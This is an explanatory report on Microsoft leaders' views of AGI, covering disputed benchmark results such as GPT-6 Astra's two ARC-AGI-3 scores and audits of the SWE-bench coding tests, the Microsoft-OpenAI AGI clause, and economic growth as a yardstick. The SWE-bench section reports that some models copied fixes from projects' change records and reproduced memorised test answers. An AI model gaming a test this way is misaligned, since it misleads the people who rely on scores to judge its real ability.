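# Microsoft's leaders on AGI milestones and whether one AI company will win

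## Who speaks for Microsoft on AGI, and what does the company have at stake?

Microsoft is one of the largest suppliers of computing power for artificial intelligence and an early investor in OpenAI, which built ChatGPT. Satya Nadella, its chairman and chief executive, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, Microsoft AI (MAI), speak often about where the technology is going. Since early 2025 Nadella has dismissed companies' own announcements of progress towards artificial general intelligence, proposed economic growth as a better yardstick, and argued that the world will have many AI models and no single winner. But in 2026 he began to warn that one model, or a few, could take most of the value in the economy. Suleyman wants Microsoft to build extremely capable AI but rejects the idea of a race to get there.

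Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches human performance across most or all intellectual tasks. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, describe it as a system as capable as an individual person at most cognitive tasks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used a more demanding definition in *Satya Nadella*, an interview of February 2025, where he described a system that automates anything anybody can do on a computer. An AI could meet Goldman and Kahn's description and still leave a good deal of office work to people. Superintelligence usually means AI that goes far beyond human performance in virtually every domain, and Goldman and Kahn write of systems that might be wiser than all of humanity combined. A narrow system that outdid every doctor at diagnosis but could do nothing else would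 be neither an AGI nor a superintelligence.

### Nadella and Suleyman

Nadella has spent most of his working life at Microsoft, 34 years by his own count when he spoke to Patel. He came from Sun Microsystems in the early 1990s, competed against Oracle and IBM in server software, and then worked on Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, while investors were telling him that Amazon had already won. He draws on this history constantly, and he infers much of what he says about AI from markets in which he has already competed. He became chief executive in 2014, and Microsoft first invested in OpenAI under him in 2019.

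Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google later bought, and then the start-up Inflection AI. He joined Microsoft in March 2024, in a deal that also brought over Karén Simonyan and other Inflection researchers, and took charge of a new consumer AI unit whose products included Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Goldman and Kahn report that a contract with OpenAI barred Microsoft from doing its own AGI research at the time. New terms removed this restriction, and on 6 November 2025 Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, with Simonyan as its chief scientist.

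In March 2026, Nadella gave Copilot to Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive who now reports directly to him, and narrowed Suleyman's role to building models. Suleyman welcomed the change because he expects most of the future intellectual-property value to be in the models themselves, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman ‘freed up’ for superintelligence push*. His reason is surprising because Nadella expects models to be plentiful and replaceable.

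It is hard to tell from outside whether the move was a promotion. Copilot was not doing well with consumers. The Indian Express cites estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that the app had just over 6 million daily users in February 2026, compared with 440 million for ChatGPT and 82 million for Google's Gemini. But Exame's *Microsoft reposiciona liderança em IA com carta branca para desenvolver a 'superinteligência'* (2026) reports that the change took about nine months to prepare, so the planning would predate those figures. Suleyman has not run Copilot since. *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership* (Millward, 2026) reports that when Roslansky, another senior executive, announced his departure in October, the people who reported to him moved to Andreou and to Charles Lamanna, who runs the platform beneath Copilot.

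### Models, clouds and kinds of market

An AI model is the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models available at a given time. The Wall Street Journal's June 2026 interview with Nadella, published in the Hindustan Times as *Satya Nadella helped usher in the AI boom*, identifies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the three companies building the most advanced proprietary models. Other developers release open-weight models, which Nadella usually calls "open source". They publish the models' parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with suitable machines can run and adapt the models. Nearly all large models run in the data centres of hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that operate cloud computing worldwide.

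The argument relies on two terms from economics. A commodity is a product whose suppliers are interchangeable to the buyer, so competition drives its price towards cost. Petrol is close to a commodity because most drivers fill up wherever it is cheapest. In a winner-take-all market, one supplier ends up with nearly all the sales or profit. Messaging apps tend that way within a country because people join the app their friends already use, and each new member makes rival apps less useful. Many markets fit neither description, including cloud computing, which has a handful of very large and profitable suppliers.

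### Microsoft's four positions in AI

Microsoft invests in OpenAI, rents cloud computing to many model companies, sells software that runs on models, and makes its own models. Some of these businesses are far larger than others. In the quarter to 30 September 2026, the whole company had sales of $92.3 billion and a net profit of $36.6 billion, according to ChannelNews' *Microsoft : Azure bondit de 48 % portant le chiffre d’affaires trimestriel*.

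As an investor, Microsoft shares in OpenAI's gains and losses. It first invested $1 billion, which Bill Gates reportedly told Nadella it would probably lose, and later committed $13.5 billion. Those sums come from TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025), a summary of a broadcast, so they are better treated as rough indications of scale than as audited figures. The effect on Microsoft's accounts is clearer. 杨 (2026) reports in *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报* that net profit grew 32 per cent year on year, but only 18 per cent excluding the OpenAI holding. The latest quarter shows a small gain on OpenAI, while the gap between the two growth rates implies a loss of around $3 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Microsoft also has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032.

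Azure, Microsoft's business of renting out computing power, is much bigger. Its customers can also choose among other companies' models through its Foundry service. In November 2026 Nadella announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and Meta's latest models were coming to Foundry, according to Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft Ignite 2026 Focuses on Building Complete Enterprise AI Stack* (2026). Azure's sales passed $100 billion in the year to June 2026, up from $75 billion the year before, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Heads For Weekly Drop*. In the following quarter they reached $33.2 billion, 48 per cent more than a year earlier and over a third of Microsoft's total sales. Azure also hosts ordinary computing, so not all of this is AI. Microsoft's commercial customers have signed contracts for a further $677 billion that it has yet to bill.

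In June 2026 Nadella told the analyst Ben Thompson that a hyperscaler cannot depend on a single model company as its main customer, because such companies will eventually build their own infrastructure. In *微软CEO深度访谈*, an account of that interview, 卜 adds that Microsoft had turned down "easy money" from new AI laboratories that wanted to rent its chips, and had kept scarce computing power for business customers, its own applications and its own research. Microsoft also has a large investment at stake, with capital spending of $45.2 billion in the September quarter alone.

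Software is Microsoft's older business, and in it the company buys models as well as selling products. The cloud version of Office, Microsoft 365, brought in $27.8 billion in the September quarter. Copilot adds AI to it for an extra charge, and every request costs Microsoft computing power, so cheaper models mean better margins. Take-up has been slow, with only 3 per cent of Office subscribers reportedly having the paid Copilot add-on in early 2026. More recently, Nadella told investors that the number of Copilot customers on usage-based billing had grown by more than 75 per cent in a quarter (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*), but that growth is hard to interpret without a starting number. The risk for Microsoft is that a model company sells office software directly. Patel asked Nadella in February 2025 whether AI models might turn Office into the commodity, and by November 2026 reporters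 were asking him about Anthropic's new office products.

Microsoft's own models are the newest and least proven part of its stake in AI. ChannelNews' breakdown of the company's sales doesn't list them separately, and their value so far probably lies in lower costs and a better bargaining position with suppliers. In a March 2026 memo, Nadella listed lower running costs among their purposes, along with advancing the frontier. That June, The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had found itself without a competitive frontier model. In November, Nadella presented new models, including Code 2 for programming and Cyber 2 Flash for security. He claimed, citing Microsoft's own comparison, that Cyber 2 Flash beats frontier models on security tasks at a fraction of the cost. If the effort fails, Microsoft will have spent heavily and will still be renting its best models from competitors.

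These positions give Nadella a strong commercial reason to want many models at low prices, because they bring customers to Azure, cut the cost of Copilot and leave room for MAI's products. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI gives him a reason to want the opposite, since it would be worth most if OpenAI won outright. Infobae's *Satya Nadella advirtió que un solo modelo de IA podría dominar* (2026) notes that the many-model future Nadella recommended in November matched what Microsoft had just put on sale.

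### The belief in a decisive lead

Microsoft's leaders dispute the view that the first company to reach AGI gains a lead nobody else can close. Patel put a version of this view to Nadella in 2025. AI already helps to produce better AI, for instance by generating training data, and a true AGI could do the work of an AI researcher. The first company to have one would use it to design its successor, which would do the same work faster, and a rival a few months behind would fall further back each month because it lacked that help. Success in the market could widen the gap, because a model that learns from its use learns most where it has the most customers, and their payments buy more computing power. The leading company could then enter almost any business that depends on thinking. Someone who accepts all this has good reason to hurry and to spend far ahead of revenue, since second place may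 be worth very little. Suleyman said in Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* that performance gains will come from recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI, and that Microsoft is pursuing it too.

### The main statements

- **February 2025.** Nadella tells Patel that when AI companies claim AGI milestones for themselves it is "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that the real benchmark is a world economy growing at 10 per cent. He does not expect a winner-take-all market in models.
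- **November 2025.** Suleyman announces the superintelligence team and its aim, a "humanist superintelligence" that stays under human control, and rejects talk of a race to AGI. Late in the year Nadella also describes a "winner's curse" in AI. Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella explains the AGI "Winner's Curse"* sums up his position: the platform will capture the value, not the frontier model.
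- **June 2026.** Nadella publishes an essay on 14 June. Moore (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns AI dominance could 'hollow out entire industries'*, reports it the next day as a warning against giving AI models too much control and information. In the Wall Street Journal interview that follows, Nadella predicts that the public will not tolerate a few models "doing all of the learning for the world". He urges firms to build "token capital", by which he means AI capability of their own.
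- **September 2026.** On the All-In podcast of 15 September Nadella advises companies to use every model and depend on none, and welcomes open models as a check on closed ones, as 林 (2026), in *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型*, reports.
- **November 2026.** After his keynote on 17 November at Ignite, Microsoft's annual conference, Nadella tells reporters that he is "AGI-pilled", slang for someone who takes the arrival of AGI very seriously. He limits this to what AGI would do to the economy and to politics. A model "has no limits", he says in the report from The Verge that Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) quotes, and "can take over the government".

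## Why does Nadella dismiss self-declared AGI milestones?

Nadella made his best-known remark about AGI in reply to a question about revenue. In the February 2025 interview, Patel said that Microsoft was earning $13 billion a year from AI, and that at its current growth rate this would reach $130 billion in about four years. He asked what Microsoft would do with that much machine intelligence, and whether it would need AGI to earn that much. Nadella said that the first thing to look for was faster growth in the whole economy, and that the industry was getting ahead of itself with "all this AGI hype". He added, "Us self-claiming some AGI milestone, that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking to me."

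A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI models. Hacking one means raising the score without a matching improvement in the underlying ability, much as a school can raise its exam results by drilling pupils on old papers. Nadella named no company or test, and his "us" includes Microsoft. In that part of the conversation, he was worried about spending. He thought companies could talk themselves into building computing capacity without checking whether customers were getting anything from it, and he said he watched Microsoft's revenue from running models for that reason.

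### What he denies about AGI

Near the end of the interview, Patel asked whether a system would ever automate all cognitive labour. Nadella objected to the definition because cognitive labour changes. For example, he said, an AI agent could sort his email and then bring him three drafts that needed his judgement, a new and more demanding task. Patel asked whether AI would ever do that task too. Nadella said it might, but that a third kind of task would then appear.

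Nadella accepts that AI could probably do today's knowledge work and may go on to do some of tomorrow's, but he denies that this would leave people with nothing to think about. The podcast's summary says he doesn't believe in AGI, and *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes him to mean that AGI won't arrive any time soon. Both go further than the transcript, in which he gives no date and doesn't rule out any capability. He also said that a runaway "takeoff" in AI might be a real problem, although he expected the courts to obstruct it first.

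A weakness in his argument is that new work keeps people busy only if they can learn it before machines do. Patel raised the case of horses, which are still better than cars on some terrain but no longer have millions of jobs. Nadella answered that people have prized this narrow kind of mental work for only about 200 years, and that there is more to human beings than that. This is a reasonable point about human worth, but it doesn't address whether people or machines would do the new jobs.

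A definition of AGI can also avoid the objection. ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of general reasoning, defines AGI in its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. New kinds of work don't change that standard, because it is based on learning rather than a list of jobs. AGI can therefore have a workable definition, but nobody has to use the same one.

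Nadella's short remark contains three claims, which need separate tests because someone could accept any one and reject the others. First, if AGI has no agreed definition, a company can choose whichever one its latest product meets. Second, companies have a motive to announce AGI, since a milestone can attract customers, staff and investors. Third, a model may legitimately get a high score and still turn out to be of little use.

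### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he believed the company had reached AGI and that "it might be about this model", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Brockman's claim is very close to what Nadella had complained about, though Brockman presented it as his own opinion, not a company finding.

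OpenAI claimed near the top of its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" a test called ARC-AGI-3, with a score of 99.9 per cent. The test is ARC Prize's collection of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them. A player's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people who finished the same level, so a player that finishes after wasting many actions scores low.

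But ARC Prize also reported a score of 62.7 per cent for the same model on the same games. The scores differ because of the harness, which TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software around a model that determines which tools it can use, what information it keeps between requests and how it handles a long history.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is deliberately plain and is the same for every company's model. The model has to rely on whatever notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness adds two features that OpenAI offers its customers. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and the other, called "compaction", condenses a long history.

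OpenAI had already argued for these features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its staff had been puzzled that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly at the games. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also began to drop the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, up from 13.3 per cent, and generated about a sixth as much text.

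ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six reasoning-effort settings. The best run in the Standard harness cost about $26,000, and the best in the Provider Adapter about $19,000.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
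| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

TNW noticed that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. On this test, the memory arrangements mattered more than the amount of reasoning.

Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. OpenAI's customers use its models with these features on, so a test without them measures a product that hardly anyone uses. ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies, which requires testing them all under the same conditions. It also expects a real AGI to manage in the Standard harness by deciding for itself what to write down, which seems a fair demand of a system presented as general.

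The problem is that OpenAI's announcement compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for Sol, which had run on the Standard harness. A footnote disclosed that Astra had run with two changed settings, but the comparison spread widely without the footnote, including in TNW's coverage, as TNW acknowledges. On a like-for-like basis, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent. A better harness can also help a rival model. TNW reports that Nvidia built one in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2 per cent, cleared every level.

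ARC Prize called Astra's performance a step change but declined to call the model AGI. Mike Knoop, one of its founders, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When the foundation launched the test, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove that a model was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. Still, Astra's 62.7 per cent is not a poor result. The scale compares a player with people who completed the level, and OpenAI estimated in July that the average human tester would score about 48 per cent on the public games. ARC Prize used a different set of games for Astra, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable.

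Fortune's reporter found that five other figures in the announcement changed between archived copies of the page on launch day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*). Astra's rate of hallucination, or made-up answers, went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and later back to 4.2. The score listed for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on a hard mathematics test fell from 87.8 per cent to 78, then rose to 83.

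OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had been correcting its estimates. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, talked of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions until the scores improve. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was unsurprised, because the exact model version and the grading set-up are often still changing just before a launch. Some of the edits also favoured Anthropic, whose models gained one to two points on a healthcare test. I think Chen's explanation is more likely for most of the changes, but a company under less pressure to publish would have finished checking first. Forlini notes that OpenAI may go public in 2027 and would like investors to see its models as the best.

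Brockman's case is weakest in linking Astra's scores to usefulness. OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work and has a benchmark for it called GDPval, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* found no GDPval score in the launch materials. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as the model it replaced and five points behind Fable 5.1, according to TNW. Astra improved on long pieces of knowledge work but did worse on a set of tasks weighted by economic value. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index with harder tasks, so these rankings apply only to the time of launch.

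### Two coding tests that broke

SWE-bench Verified looked much harder to dismiss as a measure of usefulness than exam-like games, because its 500 problems come from real software projects. The model gets a bug report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI put the set together in August 2024 by having experienced engineers review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and remove the bad ones. Companies then regularly quoted scores on it at launches.

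In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Its staff took the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each. They judged that 59.4 per cent had serious flaws. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description. In one case the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

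That comes to about 82 flawed problems, or 16 per cent of the full set. A model that had never seen the answers would therefore struggle to score much above 84 per cent, however good it was at programming. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

The models had seen some of the answers in training, though. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the test problems. All three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or the exact wording of the problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. The problems and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code, so this could easily happen without anyone intending to cheat. OpenAI concluded that further gains on the test increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench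 Pro.

Frontier models' scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that benchmark as well. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were again too strict, while others were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. If only 70 per cent of the tasks were sound, a model that scored 80.3 per cent must have passed a good number of broken ones.

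Others had already found problems with the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24 per cent of cases unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes. This copying is "benchmark hacking" in the literal sense, although the models did it rather than the companies.

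These audits support Nadella more strongly than the Astra launch does, because OpenAI had no obvious reason to discredit a test it had assembled itself or to retract its own advice. They also show a problem he didn't mention, which is that a benchmark's flaws can lower a score as well as raise it, and so may hide real ability.

### Have benchmarks tracked real gains?

The best reply to Nadella is that a flawed benchmark can still show real progress. OpenAI maintains that SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal of progress early on, before models came close to its ceiling. On ARC-AGI-3, even leaving aside the 99.9 per cent figure, Astra scored eight times as much as Sol in the harness that gave neither model special help. Both ran with the same settings, so the choice of settings can't explain the gap.

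Some of the gains also appear outside tests. Mathematicians have long tried to show that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie close together, and for more than a decade the smallest gap they could prove was 246. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped to establish 186. The company also credits Astra with improving a term, unchanged for over 80 years, in a result on unusually large gaps between primes. These are OpenAI's claims about its own product, but it published the proofs, so mathematicians can check them without trusting the company. Astra also scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath's hardest tier, so in mathematics the test and the practical results agree.

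Mathematics is a favourable case because success there is unusually easy to verify. I don't think that justifies Brockman's announcement, but it does limit what follows from Nadella's remark. Benchmarks can show, and often have shown, that one model is much better than the last at a particular kind of problem, but they can't show that a model has crossed a line called AGI. ARC Prize agrees, though it would have gained a lot of attention by saying otherwise.

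### When a declaration of AGI had legal force

An announcement of AGI had consequences under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, while for most companies it is only publicity. When Nadella spoke in February 2025, Microsoft could have lost a great deal if OpenAI had made such an announcement.

Microsoft and OpenAI's first agreement, signed in 2019, became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Lawyers could argue for years over what counts as "most" and which work is valuable.

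OpenAI held the right to declare AGI. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026), Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft's agreements gave it broad access to OpenAI's technology but no operational control, despite all the money it had invested. This put Microsoft in an awkward position, because its supplier could announce an event that would weaken Microsoft's rights.

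Those rights gave Microsoft exclusive use of OpenAI's technology, and developers who wanted to build on OpenAI's models through a cloud service had to use Azure. Both arrangements lasted only until AGI. A June analysis, Directions on Microsoft (2025), pointed out that the models underlay Microsoft's Copilot products and much of its lead in AI. OpenAI also paid Microsoft a share of its revenue, but losing those payments would have hurt Microsoft less than losing the models. The direct income was relatively modest. A Microsoft executive testified that the company had collected about $9.5 billion in total revenue through the relationship, Quartz (2026) reported.

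Press reports added a very different definition. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"* states that the companies had reportedly tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Satya Nadella dismisses AGI milestones as nonsensical benchmark hacking* gives the same figure. The definition quoted from the 2019 contract contains no sum of money, so if the reports are right, the threshold probably came from a later agreement. Microsoft's 2025 and 2026 announcements don't mention the threshold.

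The profit threshold matters for judging Nadella's motives because it protected Microsoft far better than the vague wording of 2019. Even if OpenAI had scored 100 per cent on every existing test, Microsoft's rights would not have changed until OpenAI earned the required profit.

On 28 October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement that lifted the bar on its own AGI research and let it pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, it had to keep the computing used for its models within set limits. According to the announcement, those limits were well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the day, so they left room for at least one more generation of models.

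Under the same agreement, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but the declaration would now take effect only after a panel of independent experts verified it. Microsoft would also lose less than before if the panel did so, because its rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI, subject to safety conditions. Microsoft would keep the trained models and the code to run them.

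Microsoft's exclusive rights and the revenue share would still end when AGI arrived or the panel confirmed it. Microsoft would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise keep through 2030. Under the new terms, OpenAI gained more freedom to work with other companies and promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services.

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI stated jointly that neither the definition of AGI nor the process for deciding whether it had been reached had changed. Willison (2026), a blog post tracing the clause's successive wordings, contrasts this with the agreement the companies announced on 27 April. Under the new terms (Microsoft, 2026), Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products on any cloud. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share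 of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, and the payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and Field (2026) is headlined *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*. Both are very probably right about the commercial terms, because exclusivity had already ended and the payments now stop on a date or at a cap, regardless of what OpenAI invents. However, the announcement never mentions AGI, and it does not make clear what happened to the expert panel or to Microsoft's access to research methods. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era that September, this had no visible effect on what either company owed the other.

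### How far does Microsoft's stake explain the remark?

Nadella had an obvious interest in dismissing self-declared AGI milestones. In February 2025 OpenAI could still declare AGI, which would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights. Microsoft's chief executive would have wanted the public, and any future judge, to give such a declaration no weight. He would also have wanted a high threshold for AGI, and in the same answer he proposed one, a world economy growing at 10 per cent a year. The companies renegotiated later that year, and talk of AGI as hype could have helped Microsoft's side.

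The later timing also fits the commercial explanation, since Nadella was calling himself "AGI-pilled" by November 2026, when little or no money depended on the question any more. But much stronger models had appeared in the meantime, and they could have changed his mind regardless of the contract. The reported profit threshold also weakens this explanation. If it was in force, Microsoft had little to fear from a boast about test scores, and Nadella, who knew the terms, would have known that. I suspect the contract made him readier to dismiss these milestones in public, but that he would have held much the same opinion without it.

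Nadella's case against self-declared milestones doesn't depend on his motives. ARC Prize, which had no part in the contract, refused to treat a near-perfect score on its own test as AGI. The evidence against the coding benchmarks came mainly from OpenAI, even though it had good reason to want its scores taken seriously. OpenAI also agreed in October 2025 that outside experts should check any declaration it made, which is hard to reconcile with trusting a company to announce AGI for itself.

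Nadella wants to judge AI by its effect on the wider economy instead of by AGI milestones. The Decoder observes that this suits Microsoft, whose cloud business grows as other industries adopt AI. That interest is more reason to be suspicious of his proposed measure than of his dismissal of the milestones.

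## Does economic growth work as the measure of AI progress?

Nadella proposed economic growth as an alternative to AGI milestones in one answer to Patel in February 2025, and he gave several different figures. He put growth in the developed world at 2 per cent, "and if you adjust for inflation it's zero?", adding that he was not an economist. He said that if the industry was going to compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, it should produce growth to match: "That means to me, 10%, 7%, developed world, inflation-adjusted, growing at 5%." He ended with the figure people remember, "the world growing at 10%".

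He probably meant 10 per cent for the world and 5 per cent for rich countries, since poorer countries usually have more room to grow. It is unclear what the 7 per cent refers to. He also didn't say whether the 10 per cent was adjusted for inflation. Rising prices alone could meet an unadjusted target, so the proposal only makes sense if growth is measured after inflation.

Nadella's starting point is wrong because he subtracted inflation twice. The 2 per cent growth that people usually quote for rich countries is already adjusted for inflation. Those economies are growing, though slowly, and his 5 per cent would be about two and a half times their present pace.

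### What growth of 10 per cent would mean

Small differences in annual growth rates become very large differences in output over time because each year's growth builds on the last. An economy that grows at a rate *g* doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years, or roughly 70 divided by the growth rate in percent.

| Real growth a year | Time to double | Size after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.5 times |
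| 5% | 14 years | 2.7 times |
| 7% | 10 years | 3.9 times |
| 10% | 7 years | 6.7 times |
| 30% | under 3 years | 190 times |

The last row is the rate that economists who study AI usually call "explosive" growth.

Patel took the world economy to be worth about $100 trillion, so growth of 10 per cent would add $10 trillion in the first year. Not all of that would be due to AI. The world economy has recently grown at about 3 per cent a year, so the gain over a normal year would be about $7 trillion. After ten years, the world economy would be worth about $259 trillion at 10 per cent growth, compared with about $134 trillion at 3 per cent.

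Patel then asked why Microsoft was spending $80 billion on computing rather than $800 billion if it thought growth like this was possible. Nadella agreed with the logic but was wary of building ahead of demand. He expected other companies to build too much and looked forward to leasing their capacity cheaply in 2027 and 2028. According to the podcast's summary, he believes in 10 per cent growth, but in the answer itself he gives no date for it and treats it as a standard the industry hasn't met.

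### The comparison with the Industrial Revolution

Britain's economy grew far more slowly than 10 per cent a year throughout the Industrial Revolution. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, whose estimates are still a common starting point, put growth at a little over 1 per cent a year in the last two decades of the 18th century and just under 2 per cent between 1801 and 1831. The population was growing fast, so output per person rose much more slowly.

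Growth rates near 10 per cent are typical of countries that are catching up, because they can adopt technology that others have already developed. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) compares growth of 12 per cent to the peaks East Asian economies reached in the 20th century. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the historical maximum for long-term growth at around 3 per cent a year. Nadella is therefore asking for growth that no technology has yet produced for the world as a whole.

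The comparison works better if it is about how much growth sped up. World growth was very slow before industrialisation, and Erdil and Besiroglu say the Industrial Revolution made it about ten times faster. Another tenfold increase would raise it from 3 per cent to 30 per cent, so Nadella's 10 per cent is modest by that standard.

In November 2025 he was more careful about the history, telling Patel that economic growth had appeared only after 70 years of diffusion, the gradual spread of a technology through the economy. He thought AI might need 20 or 25 years, and said he would love to see 200 years of the Industrial Revolution compressed into 20, "if we're lucky".

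Taken literally, that hope is even more ambitious than his benchmark. An economy that grows at 1.5 per cent a year for 200 years becomes about 20 times larger, and it would have to grow at 16 per cent a year to do the same in 20 years. Nadella was speaking loosely, but his account of history is a problem for his proposal. In February he had called growth "the first thing we have to observe", but by November he was saying that it arrives decades after the technology.

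### Why output can lag behind ability

Nadella's main explanation for the delay is that companies have to reorganise their work. Before personal computers, he told Patel in February, a multinational prepared a sales forecast by sending around faxes, then a memo with the figures copied into it. The forecast might be ready just in time for the next quarter. Email and spreadsheets helped little until people began sending around a single spreadsheet for everyone to fill in, instead of a memo.

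Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave similar reasons. They said productivity gains came several decades after the adoption of electricity, cars and personal computers. Power stations and data centres also take years to build. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) says electricity took 40 years to spread and computers took 20, but that AI might speed up its own adoption by helping companies with paperwork and regulatory approval.

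Another cause is a bottleneck, a step that limits everything else. Suppose a report takes an employee eight hours to draft and a manager two hours to check. AI that drafts it instantly cuts the work from ten hours to two, so the office could produce at most five times as many reports. If the manager has no spare time, the office will produce no more than before. A whole economy can have the same problem. If AI makes software and advertising very cheap but does little for nursing or teaching, people will spend a growing share of their money on nursing and teaching, where productivity has hardly changed. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol.

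Some benefits of AI may never appear in the growth figures. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, mostly covers things that people pay for. A patient who gets a free and accurate explanation of a diagnosis from a chatbot is better off, but GDP doesn't rise. It may even fall, if the patient would otherwise have paid for a second appointment. Falling AI prices make the benefits harder to judge, because customers can get far more for the same spending and statisticians must estimate how much the product has improved.

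However, unmeasured benefits are a weak explanation for a gap that lasts decades. If AI took over a large part of paid work, millions of people would be free to produce other things, most of which would count towards GDP.

### From code written to software used

Programming is a good place to look for the lag, because AI is more advanced there than in most other work and developers leave a record of each step. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code. They combined the public record with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tool, and compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had access to such tools.

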